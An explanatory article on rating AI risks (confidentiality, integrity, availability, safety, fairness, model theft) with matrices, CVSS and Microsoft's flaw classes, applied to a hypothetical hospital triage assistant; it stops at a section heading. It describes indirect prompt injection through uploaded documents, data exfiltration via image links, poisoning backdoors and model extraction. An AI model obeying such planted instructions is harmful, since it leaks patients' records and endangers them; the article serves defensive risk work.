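# Risk assessment for AI systems: rating confidentiality, integrity, availability, safety, fairness and model theft, and choosing what to test first

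## What is rated: six kinds of harm, with their likelihood and impact

Risk assessment for AI systems means listing the ways a system could suffer or cause harm, judging how likely and how bad each is, and using this to decide what to test and repair first. Security teams have long done the same for networks and databases. An AI system also faces attacks that ordinary software does not, and it can cause harm without an attacker, such as when a medical chatbot gives wrong advice. Companies that train models make these assessments, as do hospitals, banks and public bodies that buy a model and build a service around it.

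Nobody has time to test for everything. *AI Security Overview* opens a guide to AI threats and countermeasures that runs to more than 300 pages, written by OWASP, a volunteer community of security specialists. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that trying to remove every risk can be counterproductive, because an organisation that expects to prevent all failures allocates its scarce resources badly.

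### Six kinds of harm

Information security sorts harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means that data and the system's behaviour stay as their owner intends. Availability means that users can use the system when they need it. NIST (2025) applies all three to predictive models in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where the corresponding harms are called privacy compromise, integrity violation and availability breakdown.

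Each of these harms has forms specific to AI. One loss of confidentiality is membership inference, in which an outsider feeds a person's details into a model and judges from the output whether that person was in the training data. OWASP advises worrying about this only where membership is itself sensitive, as with a model trained on the histories of criminals. One attack on integrity is the backdoor, a form of data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from or looks up). The attacker plants training examples that carry a certain pattern and, once the owner has trained on them, submits an input with the same pattern to get a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. An energy-latency attack reduces availability by sending queries that need unusual amounts of computation, which slows the model down for everybody else. The attacker needs no inside knowledge to do this, only the ability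 to send queries.

The six kinds of harm are outcomes, and one attack technique can cause several of them. Poisoned training data can make a model useless to everyone or change only a few answers the attacker chose, so NIST lists poisoning under both availability and integrity. OWASP classifies manipulation by the attacker's aim, counting it as a harm to integrity if it is meant to deceive users and to availability if it is meant to disrupt normal operations.

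Safety and fairness come from outside this tradition. A safety failure injures people or endangers their health. A fairness failure treats some groups worse than others without good reason, though OWASP notes that some define fairness as equal treatment and others as justified treatment, which is broader. Both kinds of failure can happen without an attacker. For example, a model can act unsafely because its training data were bad or because its predictions are estimates and some are wrong.

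Recent studies of medical AI have found both safety and fairness problems. The first independent safety analysis of ChatGPT Health found that it did not always respond reliably to emergencies or to users with suicidal thoughts, according to Gesund.at's *ChatGPT Health* (2026). Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center took real emergency records from two US medical centres and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one in each pair later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to see first, then changed a single detail. Across 221,556 tests, one stigmatising detail in the record moved some high-risk patients down the queue, as Alexander (2026) reported in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Microsoft warns in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* that models also perform unevenly across languages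 and dialects, and that these gaps matter "even in the absence of malicious intent".

Attackers can of course cause unsafe or unfair behaviour too, which is why the categories overlap. The division between attack and accident nevertheless runs through official work on incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. (NIST has begun to write "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".)

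The sixth kind of harm is model theft, which means obtaining a model without permission. An attacker can take the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, or copy that behaviour through queries. Strictly speaking, model theft is a loss of confidentiality. OWASP classes it as disclosure of the model's intellectual property, and NIST classes model extraction, its term for attacks that draw out information about a model, as a privacy attack.

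Lists of AI risks commonly include model theft as a separate item because the model is itself the asset. The owner of a leaked model loses exclusive use of something it paid to build, even if no patient ever notices, whereas a leak of medical records harms patients and the hospital has to answer for it. Microsoft names model theft beside data poisoning among the threats that AI adds to the traditional ones. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) counts AI models among the assets that public bodies should protect and mentions unprotected weights as a weakness in its *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026). Theft can also make other attacks more likely because, as OWASP observes, a thief with a private copy can rehearse them without the owner noticing.

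These categories are still changing. In November 2026 NIST published a draft successor to its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agentic systems, which are models that take actions, such as sending a message or changing a database, as well as writing answers.

### Risk, likelihood, impact and severity

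A risk is a possible harmful event, described by how likely it is and how bad it would be. Most organisations' risk registers use the word in this sense and list each risk as an entry. NIST uses it a little differently, for a quantity: the "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the size of its consequences. Calling this quantity the *level* of a risk avoids confusing the two senses. NIST's definition also includes good consequences, which ratings of harm leave out.

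This definition comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which NIST is revising. According to a notice now on the framework, the White House instructed NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The definition of risk should stay the same, since NIST adapted it from the international standard ISO 31000 and a US government circular, neither of which is about AI. It is less certain how NIST will treat fairness in the revision.

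Likelihood can mean the number of events expected in a stated period or the chance that at least one happens in that period. If events occur independently at a steady average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. An event with a rate of 0.2 a year, or once in five years on average, has an 18% chance of happening in any one year and a 63% chance of happening within five. For rare events, the one-year chance is almost equal to the rate, so a rate of 0.05 a year gives a 4.9% chance. For frequent events, the rate is more informative, because an event that happens 6 times a year on average and one that happens 90 times both have a better than 99% chance of happening at least once in a year.

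How to judge likelihood depends on whether there is an attacker. For attacks, OWASP collects factors from several existing methods: the attacker's access, means and motive, the number of potential attackers, their risk of getting caught, how susceptible the system is, and the record of past incidents. Most of these factors don't apply when a model misjudges a patient without any attack. The likelihood then depends on how many people use the system and how often it errs on cases like theirs.

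Impact is the harm done to the organisation or to other people if the event happens. NIST includes harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment. An organisation that counts only its own losses will leave out most of the harm from a safety or fairness failure, except where that harm leads to a lawsuit or fine against it.

In its plain sense, severity means how bad a flaw or harm is, regardless of how likely it is. Some writers also use the word for the combined rating of likelihood and impact. OWASP uses both senses on one page. In one passage it describes the level of risk as likelihood and severity together, and in another it describes the risks of highest severity as those with high likelihood and high impact. Anyone comparing two scores has to check which sense applies, because a severe but unlikely event can be at the top of one list and halfway down the other.

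Many assessors have no figures, so they use an ordinal scale, a set of ranked levels such as 1 to 5. The levels give an order but no distances or ratios. If a hospital scores a $40,000 loss as 2 and an $8 million loss as 5, the scores don't show that the second loss is 200 times the first.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. NIST, which takes its definition from an ISO vocabulary, says this risk directly affects users and communities, and that documenting it requires the provider to think through what it is releasing. Microsoft considers some residual risk expected in AI systems, not an engineering failure, because the same input can produce different outputs at different times.

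### The usual sequence

An assessor usually lists the assets and the threats to them, rates each risk, ranks the risks, tests the highest, treats any that need it, and then rates the risks again.

Listing assets comes first because a threat matters only if it endangers something worth protecting. The inventory that NCSC-IE suggests to public bodies includes data, access-control systems, models, agents that act on the models' output, working processes and suppliers. Microsoft also counts users' safety and their trust in the system as assets, and says that teams often under-protect such abstract assets although failures there do the most lasting damage. A team that lists only databases and passwords will find only threats to those, and will not rate safety or fairness.

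The next step is to narrow the catalogue of threats to those that apply. OWASP does this by asking who trained the model, whether the system inserts outside documents into the model's input, and whether the model can trigger actions. This rules out many threats. For example, an owner whose training data are not sensitive need not defend against attempts to reconstruct them.

It also helps to know which threats are new. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) classes a vulnerability as specific to AI if it arises only because AI is present. A weakness that would exist in any software belongs to ordinary security, but it still needs a place on the list, since the easiest way to steal a model's weights may be to break into the server that stores them.

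Assessors then rate and rank the risks, though practitioners disagree on the methods. The ranking guides what they test. NIST asks for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process where the risk is highest. Testing can include red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave as an attacker or a careless user might. Assessors use the test results to revise the ratings, but OWASP cautions that a test describes how a system behaved with particular data, in a particular version and configuration, and does not prove that the system is correct.

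An organisation can treat a risk by reducing it with safeguards, transferring it (to an insurer, for example), avoiding it by dropping the feature, or accepting it. The organisation must decide separately how much risk to accept, because a rating can't determine that. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, but it says development and deployment should stop where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risk is present.

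The second rating measures the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. It is rarely the last, because suppliers update models and users find new uses for AI systems after release. According to OWASP, a new model, prompt, document source or tool can invalidate earlier evidence and so calls for a new test. Teams also don't work through the steps in order, and may well return to their list of assets after a surprising test result. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sets out the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), cautions that the actions under them are not a checklist and not necessarily an ordered set of steps.

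### A hospital triage assistant

Rating methods are easiest to compare on one system. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes (further trains) a general-purpose language model for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Patients write to the resulting assistant and upload documents. It reads these along with their medical records, looks up clinical guidelines, judges how soon each patient needs care, and sends messages. The hospital also sells the service to partner clinics, whose software submits cases through an interface and receives the assistant's answers.

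The system is invented, but researchers are already studying similar ones. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage. In four studies of adult emergency patients, the models distinguished those who went on to need critical care or deteriorate from the rest with a pooled score of 0.874, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The reviewers' modelling suggested 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, but also 45 to 120 more false alarms. They want trials at several hospitals, and audits of how the models treat different groups of patients, before anyone uses such systems routinely.

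Most of the assistant's exposure comes from the features that make it useful. OWASP describes a "lethal trifecta" of conditions under which an AI system can leak sensitive data: outsiders can get text into the model's input, the model can access confidential information, and it can send information out. The triage assistant meets all three. A patient's upload could contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if they came from the hospital, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The guideline lookup lets anyone who can edit a guideline page influence the advice, and the clinics' interface lets outsiders keep collecting the model's answers.

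The table gives one risk of each kind. All the rates and losses are invented, but they are taken as true so that every method uses the same facts. They describe the assistant before anyone adds new safeguards. The column of chances is calculated from the rates using the formula above.

| Kind of harm | Event | Events a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
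| Confidentiality | An uploaded document makes the assistant send out patient records | 0.2 | 18% | $5 million |
| Integrity | An altered guideline page changes its advice | 0.05 | 5% | $3 million |
| Availability | A flood of costly requests takes it offline | 6 | over 99% | $40,000 |
| Safety | It tells an emergency patient to wait | 0.5 | 39% | $8 million |
| Fairness | It under-rates the urgency of a patient writing in a second language | 90 | over 99% | $30,000 |
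| Model theft | A partner clinic copies the model through queries | 0.08 | 8% | $12 million |

Assessors could dispute some of the table's choices in a real assessment. The leak of records begins with a breach of integrity, since the hidden instructions change how the model behaves, but it counts under confidentiality because the harm is the disclosure. Bad advice caused by a tampered guideline belongs in the integrity row, and the safety row covers only the assistant's own mistakes. Assigning each harm to a single row keeps the hospital from counting the same injury twice.

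The likelihood and impact ratings also depend on what counts as one event. Each of the 90 fairness events is one patient whom the assistant placed too low in the queue, about one every four days. An assessor could instead count the underlying flaw as a single event that occurs once a year and costs $2.7 million. The patients and the yearly total would be the same, but the problem would be rated as occasional and grave instead of frequent and minor. A ranking based mainly on the size of a single event would then place it quite differently.

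The safety row counts every emergency patient whom the assistant wrongly tells to wait, including those whom a nurse would have misjudged too. It therefore measures harm done by the system. To learn whether patients were better off before, the hospital would also need to know how often nurses make the same mistake. NIST notes that assessing a system meant to replace or assist human work requires some human baseline, and that such baselines are hard to establish.

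Money gives the six rows a common unit. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on stating technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against the enterprise's other risks. For an outage, this mostly means adding up lost fees, overtime and computing costs. Putting a money value on harm to a patient in a waiting room, or on a longer wait caused by the language a patient writes in, is far more contentious, and some practitioners reject it altogether. The $8 million and the $30,000 are assumptions made for comparison, not estimates of what an injury or an injustice is worth.

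## The case for rating likelihood and impact on a matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of impact along the other. The assessor rates each risk's likelihood and impact, and the cell where the two ratings meet gives the level of risk. OWASP, which calls the grid a heat map, says organisations commonly set their priorities this way. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which covers information systems in general, contains a sample matrix. So does the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) wrote for teams that build or buy AI.

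International standards permit the method without requiring it. The main one for security is ISO/IEC 27005, which is intended for organisations of all types (ISO, 2022). According to the training and certification body PECB (*ISO/IEC 27005:2022*), the current edition added semi-quantitative analysis to the qualitative and quantitative analysis already in the standard. OWASP also lists ISO 23894, a standard on managing AI risks, among the frameworks that organisations follow.

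### Why use ranked levels

The main argument for ranked levels is that they suit the information assessors usually have. NIST says that facts about threats may be vague and highly uncertain early in a system's life, and that a qualitative assessment with only a few factors may then be appropriate. Numerical estimates take expert time and sometimes special tools, and they lose much of their rigour if they rest on subjective guesses. Wide levels let assessors ignore some of the uncertainty. If one level runs from 0.1 to 1 leaks of patient records a year, an assessor can choose it without knowing whether the rate is 0.15 or 0.6.

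Levels also let people from different professions discuss the same table. A triage nurse who has never built a probability model can still object to rating a two-hour delay as "minor". CDDO lists eight roles for a risk team, including senior leaders, lawyers, data scientists, security staff and end users. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends in its *RAI Risk Assessment* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI) that an organisation design its method with its risk committee, developers and prospective buyers.

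Research on how people read risk assessments gives this argument some support. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi note that industry mostly records security risks in tables while academics favour diagrams, and that MSc students in experiments understood tables better than icon-based diagrams. Those tables were written lists of threats and safeguards, so the finding supports using a risk register more directly than using a matrix.

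NIST also warns that with few levels, many risks get the same rating and are hard to rank against each other, and that experts may reach very different results unless each level has a clear definition or a good example. To reduce these problems, it suggests writing the reason beside each rating and combining ratings by a fixed rule. CSIRO adds that organisations often rate their risks once and never return to them, and that rating can take attention and money away from repairs.

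Many assessors therefore choose a semi-quantitative matrix, in which each level has a number and often a range, such as 1 to 10 events a year. The range gives the team something definite to argue about, and the number lets them sort the risks.

### Screening out threats that cannot apply

The table gives OWASP's main screening questions, with answers for the hospital's triage assistant.

| Question | Threats to consider | Triage assistant |
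|---|---|---|
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | If the supplier, a model altered before delivery; if the owner, poisoned data or tampering during development | Both, as the hospital fine-tunes a supplier's model |
| Who runs the model? | Attackers altering the model in use, which whoever runs it must prevent | Depends on the hosting arrangement |
| Does the system add other data to the model's input? | Tampering with those data, or leaks of them | Yes: records and guidelines |
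| Can the model trigger actions? | Greater harm from any manipulation | Yes: it sends messages |
| Are the training data sensitive? | Leaks through the model's answers or from the development systems | Yes, if they include patient records |
| Are users' inputs sensitive? | Leaks of inputs, especially at a supplier | Yes |
| Is the owner's model intellectual property? | Theft through queries or from the servers | Yes: the hospital sells the service |

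OWASP asks no screening question about floods of costly requests, because it tells every owner to guard against them.

A threat can pass the first question and still need no treatment. Any agent built on a language model is in theory open to indirect prompt injection. But if the owner worries only about leaks of company data, and the agent has no way to send data to an attacker, OWASP says the threat remains theoretical and the owner does not have to treat the risk.

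Lacking an email tool isn't enough to qualify a system for this exemption. OWASP points out that a manipulated model can still send data out by writing a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the web address. An owner who relies on the exemption therefore has to check both which tools the model can use and how the system displays its output. The triage assistant doesn't qualify, since it sends messages. The hospital also fears wrong advice, which hidden instructions could cause without any data leaving the hospital.

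NIST has a scale for rating the relevance of threats that are neither clearly present nor clearly absent. A threat is "confirmed" if the organisation itself has seen it and "expected" if its peers or partners have. The next three levels down are for threats that a trusted source has reported, those that a trusted source has predicted, and those that a somewhat credible source has described. The last level is "not applicable". A hospital could use this scale to decide how much time to spend on a newly published attack.

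OWASP's questions cover only attacks, so a team that used only these would miss most safety and fairness failures. CDDO's toolkit has a bank of questions for each of nine categories of risk, including fairness, technical robustness, and harm to people and the environment. One question is whether the system unfairly advantages or disadvantages a particular group, which would prompt the hospital to consider patients who write in a second language.

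### Choosing the levels

OWASP draws its likelihood factors from ISO/IEC 27005, FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) and an older method of its own. All three include the attacker's motive and capabilities. Only FAIR includes the attacker's risk of getting caught, only ISO/IEC 27005 includes past incidents, and only OWASP's older method includes the number of potential attackers.

Based on these factors, a leak of medical records from the triage assistant should get a higher likelihood rating than theft of the model, even if nobody can put a figure on either. Both attacks come through ordinary use. Any patient can upload a document, hidden instructions take little skill to write, and medical records are worth stealing. Copying the model takes more skill and many queries, and only a few partner clinics have the necessary access. Each clinic has also signed a contract and would lose the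 service if the hospital noticed the copying.

Motive depends heavily on the setting. OWASP contrasts a spammer, who gains by getting a message past a filter, with a patient who submits a photo of a skin complaint and gains nothing from a wrong diagnosis. Even that patient might have a motive if faking a disease could bring compensation from a restaurant. In triage, some patients have a more ordinary motive, which is to be seen sooner.

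NIST has assessors rate likelihood in three steps. They rate how likely someone is to attempt the attack (or, for an accident, how likely it is to occur), then how likely the event is to cause harm once it has begun, and finally combine the two ratings using a table. If attempts at prompt injection are highly likely but each is unlikely to succeed, the overall likelihood in NIST's table is moderate. Separating the steps helps with planning tests, because red teaming can measure how often an attack succeeds but reveals little about how many people will try it.

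For accidents, NIST ties its likelihood levels to frequencies, from "very low" for less than once in ten years to "very high" for more than 100 times a year. For attacks, it describes the levels only in words, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". NIST calls the result a likelihood score, based on evidence, experience and judgement, rather than likelihood in the strict statistical sense.

Some AI-specific scales rate how easy an attack is. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) gives a 1 to attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, such as poisoning a model's weights. It gives a 5 to attacks that need minimal expertise because automated tools exist, such as typing malicious instructions directly into a chatbot. Ease is simpler to judge than frequency, but an easy attack that nobody has a reason to make would score 5 and still hardly ever happen.

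Impact levels need definitions that fit the service. In NIST's scale, loss of life or life-threatening injury makes an impact high, and several effects that serious make it very high. CDDO's measurable indicators cover money, downtime, staff turnover, complaints and delays, among other things, but not injuries. A delay of under an hour counts as negligible, which may be reasonable for a licence application but not for a patient with a heart attack. A hospital using CDDO's scale would have to add its own measure of injury to avoid understating its worst risk.

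Finally, the assessor combines the two levels. CDDO multiplies them, so a frequent minor harm (5×2) scores the same as a rare catastrophic one (2×5). NIST's sample matrix is a lookup table that gives impact more weight. It rates a very likely event of low impact as a low risk, and an unlikely event of very high impact as a moderate one. No risk in the table ranks above its impact level. NIST presents the table as a starting point and expects each organisation to choose its own rule.

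### Scoring the triage assistant

Suppose the hospital divides likelihood into five levels, with boundaries at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 events a year, and impact into five levels, with boundaries at $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. It multiplies the two level numbers and calls a score of 20 or more critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium and below 6 low. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use the same score bands. The last column scores the same events on CDDO's levels, using the chance of at least one event in a year and the financial loss.

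| Kind of harm | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Band | Score on CDDO's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 3 | 4 | 12 | High | 2×5 = 10 |
| Safety | 3 | 4 | 12 | High | 3×5 = 15 |
| Fairness | 5 | 2 | 10 | Medium | 5×2 = 10 |
| Model theft | 2 | 5 | 10 | Medium | 2×5 = 10 |
| Integrity | 2 | 4 | 8 | Medium | 1×5 = 5 |
| Availability | 4 | 2 | 8 | Medium | 5×2 = 10 |

Using its own scale, the hospital would test first for leaks of patient records and for emergency patients being told to wait. No risk is rated critical or low. A team could produce this table in an afternoon, and anyone who disagreed could point to the level they thought was wrong.

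CDDO's levels produce a different order from the same facts. Safety ranks first, the next four risks tie, and integrity drops to last. The top impact level begins at £1 million, so a $3 million loss and a $12 million loss both score 5. The top likelihood level begins at 80%, so six outages a year and 90 fairness failures get the same likelihood score. These levels would separate the risks of a small project better than those of a hospital. An organisation should therefore choose breaks between levels that spread out the risks it actually faces, and set them before scoring so that nobody can move a break to get a favoured result.

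If the hospital counted the fairness flaw as one event a year instead of 90, its impact level would rise from 2 to 4. One event a year is on the boundary between likelihood levels 3 and 4, so the score would be 12 or 16, both in the high band. NIST warns of a related problem, that a recurring risk can do more total harm than an assessment of a single event suggests. It seems safer to score such a flaw both ways on a matrix and discuss the difference.

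Teams have to settle ties outside the matrix. CDDO lets them give some categories more weight. It also asks an organisation's board to approve a risk appetite, which is how much risk the organisation will accept, on a scale from "averse" to "eager". The appetite can differ by category. A public hospital might be averse to unfair treatment but open to some financial loss, so it would deal with fairness before model theft even though both score 10.

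After repairs, the team scores the risks again. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did this with a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. They rated indirect prompt injection 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a critical score of 20. Then they stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and enclosed emails in markers that set them apart from instructions. The success rate fell to 15%, and they reduced the likelihood rating to 2, which lowered the score to 10.

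The measured fall is good evidence that the repairs worked against those prompts in that sandbox. The new score is less well founded, because the likelihood scale is based on how easy an attack is to mount and doesn't match success rates to levels. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement and that raters could disagree.

### Microsoft's starter matrix

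An organisation with no ratings of its own can start from a published set. Microsoft's 2021 guidance includes a matrix of ratings for five types of attack. The guidance was prompted partly by a survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

| Attack type | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (copying the model through queries) | High | Low | High |
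| Evasion (crafting an input to get a wrong decision) | High | Medium | High |
| Inference (finding out whether a person was in the training data) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Inversion (reconstructing training data from the model) | Medium | High | Medium |
| Poisoning | Low | High | Low |

Microsoft doesn't combine the columns into a risk level. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, multiplying likelihood by impact gives 6 for evasion and inversion, 4 for inference, and 3 for extraction and poisoning. The exploitability column repeats the likelihood column in every row, so it doesn't affect the order.

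Microsoft says likelihood depends mainly on whether attackers can get at the model and whether techniques for the attack are available. The owner can do little about published techniques but can restrict access. Microsoft suggests controlling access at the points where outsiders connect, dividing up the network and limiting the rate of queries. If the hospital limited each partner clinic's queries, copying the model would be slower and easier to notice.

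Microsoft calls the table basic and advises organisations to fill in their own with security architects, machine-learning engineers and AI red team members. That advice matters more now than in 2021, because some of the ratings are out of date. The table has no row for prompt injection, which OWASP considers the key threat in most agentic systems. Microsoft rates inference and inversion as medium likelihood, whereas OWASP now considers both typically low to zero risks for generative AI. OWASP also considers poisoning generally a greater risk for generative models than for other AI, because their training data come from many sources that are hard to control. Microsoft rates the impact of extraction as low, but the hospital, which sells access to its model, rates the loss from theft at the highest level.

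The same guidance has a separate severity scale, which rates a system by what the organisation uses it for, regardless of particular attacks. A model is critical if it handles sensitive personal data, if its use could lead to physical harm or death, or if it supports critical infrastructure such as health services. The triage assistant meets all three conditions. An organisation with dozens of AI systems can use this scale to quickly choose which ones to assess first.

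### How well people read a matrix

A matrix is useful only if the people who make decisions can read it correctly. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested this in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), using two online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. They described hypothetical flood risks to each participant in either a matrix or a short text. As in many real matrices, the levels rose in multiples, with each level of likelihood five times the one below.

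In the first experiment, participants answered eight simple questions, such as how likely a given risk was, and 18 harder ones that involved comparing risks or the effects of reducing them. Readers of a standard matrix answered an average of 6.80 of the simple questions correctly, but only 7.60 of the harder ones. Readers of the text averaged 7.21 on the harder questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Readers of a third design, whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, averaged 7.75, a small but statistically significant improvement over the text.

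In the second experiment, some participants saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. Participants with the ordinary labels got an average of 7.61 of the 18 comparisons right, and those with the multiplying labels got 10.39. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that participants could answer by reading the ratio off the labels. Enlarging the cells again made little difference, with no significant advantage over the standard grid in either experiment.

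Each of the hospital's levels is ten times the one below, so the equivalent labels would be 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. These labels would make it clearer to a manager that moving a risk down one level can mean cutting its frequency by 90%. Relabelling is easy, but it also changes the results of multiplication. Multiplying the new labels would give fairness and theft the same score as confidentiality and safety, which suggests why there are mathematical objections to multiplying 1-to-5 scores.

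Large labels could make a rough guess look precise. Sutherland and colleagues agree, but think vague words are a greater danger, noting that intelligence analysts have taken "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Some people will probably resist the new labels, since 42% of participants preferred the linear ones and 35% preferred the multiplying ones. However, participants who had used the multiplying labels during the experiment were about equally likely to prefer either kind.

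These results come from members of the public who looked at one or two risks at a time, most of whom had no experience with matrices. Professionals who use matrices every week may do better, and the researchers call for more work on that group. The finding still matters for AI risk teams, because the lawyers, managers and end users the method involves often read matrices only occasionally.

Colour can also mislead. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet on this research by Sutherland and Protopopescu, reports that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out of a matrix intended to inform. *Color and Risk Evaluation* quotes a 2023 paper by Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman, which suggests that colour may be more suitable where a matrix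 sets an action standard, the level at which staff must reduce a risk.

In the triage assistant example, the bias could distort a budget. Cutting leaks of patient records from 0.2 to 0.09 a year would lower that risk's score from 12 to 8 and change its colour from high to medium. Cutting fairness failures from 90 to 9 a year would spare 81 patients annually, but it would lower the score only from 10 to 8 and leave the colour unchanged.

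## The case for scoring severity with a formula

The hospital's own matrix and CDDO's levels rank the same six risks differently. That may not matter inside one organisation, but it does for a flaw in software that thousands of organisations run. The researcher who finds the flaw, the supplier who repairs it and the customers who install the repair all need to know how urgent it is, and they can't meet to agree on what counts as "major".

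Vulnerability managers, the security staff who track flaws and decide when to fix them, therefore prefer fixed questions and a published formula, so that two teams that give the same answers always get the same score. The score measures only how severe the flaw is. The supplier can't know how likely an attack on a particular hospital is, so the hospital adds its own judgement afterwards. Researchers have studied separately whether assessors give the same answers and whether high scores predict real attacks.

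### How CVSS scores a flaw

The standard formula for scoring severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). According to NIST's *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support*, CVSS captures a flaw's main characteristics and produces a number that reflects its severity. Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023. Scores run from 0 to 10, with 4.0 to 6.9 counting as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical.

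The table lists the questions used to calculate the basic score. The last column gives the answers for a flaw in the triage assistant, which follows instructions hidden in uploaded documents and so could be made to send out patient records.

| Question | Possible answers | Triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| From where can the attacker reach the system? | Any network, a nearby network, the machine itself, physical contact | Any network |
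| Must the attacker get round defences? | Low or high complexity | Low |
| Does the attack need special conditions? | None or present | None |
| What access does the attacker need first? | None, low, high | Low: a patient's account |
| Must another person take part? | No, passively, actively | No |
| What happens to the flawed system's confidentiality, integrity and availability? | High, low or no impact on each | High, none, none |
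| What happens to the same three properties of other systems? | High, low or no impact on each | None |

These answers give 7.1, a high score. A flood of resource-intensive requests that takes the assistant offline also gets 7.1, because the only change is that the high impact falls on availability instead of confidentiality. The hospital can separate the two scores by setting its own requirements for each property, as FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains.

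The CVSS base score assumes the worst about both the threat and the setting, and FIRST expects users to amend those assumptions with local knowledge at this second stage. Version 4.0 calls the score CVSS-B when it is the base score alone, CVSS-BT when threat information is added, CVSS-BE when the environment is added and CVSS-BTE when both are. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) reports that FIRST wanted the names to reinforce the idea that CVSS is more than its base score.

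Scoring the flawed system separately from connected ones suits AI agents, since an agent that obeys an attacker can harm every system it can reach. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* calls the connected ones "subsequent systems" and includes human safety when scoring them. Drawing the boundary takes judgement. If the hospital keeps its records in a separate database, one assessor may treat the database as part of the assistant and another as a connected system, and their scores may differ.

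Critics said the previous version represented human safety badly. Version 4.0 added an optional safety value, which Rapid7 (2023) lists as "present" or "negligible", based on the injury categories in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard. This value informs readers but does not change the score. An organisation can also enter a safety value among its own environmental metrics, and that value does affect the score. Both values describe injuries that result when someone exploits a flaw.

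### Microsoft's classification of AI flaws

Fixed questions can produce a severity rating without arithmetic. Microsoft sorts reported AI flaws with a lookup table. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced the table as a common framework for outside researchers and Microsoft's own security engineers. The table's main entries are as follows.

| Flaw | What decides the severity | Severity |
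|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges | Works without a click | Critical |
| | Needs one or more clicks | Important |
| Poisoning of a model during training | The model's output affects other users | Critical |
| | It affects only the attacker | Low |
| Copying a model through queries | The model is confidential | Critical |
| | The model is for general use inside the company | Important |
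| | The model is public | Low |
| Reconstructing training records | The records are confidential | Important |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | The records are confidential | Moderate |

Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so the table alone doesn't determine its decision. Microsoft's 2021 starter matrix rated the impact of extraction as low for every model, but the table now bases the severity of copying a model on how confidential that model is. If the hospital classes its fine-tuned model as confidential, a flaw that lets a partner clinic copy it is critical, as is the leak through uploaded documents, which needs no click from the victim.

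Harmful content has no severity level in this table. When an injected instruction only changes what the model writes, Microsoft calls the result a content-related issue and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. That seems reasonable for a chatbot that insults its user, but it suits the triage assistant poorly. An altered guideline page could change the advice to a patient with chest pain, and that flaw would probably still count as a content issue because the attack would not take any data or use anyone's privileges.

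Microsoft also excludes plain mistakes, where an input produces a wrong output. To report a vulnerability, a researcher must show that a particular change to a valid input consistently causes the error and affects security. An earlier Microsoft guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) builds on research into both malicious and accidental failures of machine learning, but likewise covers only the malicious ones.

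### How AIVSS adjusts a score for agents

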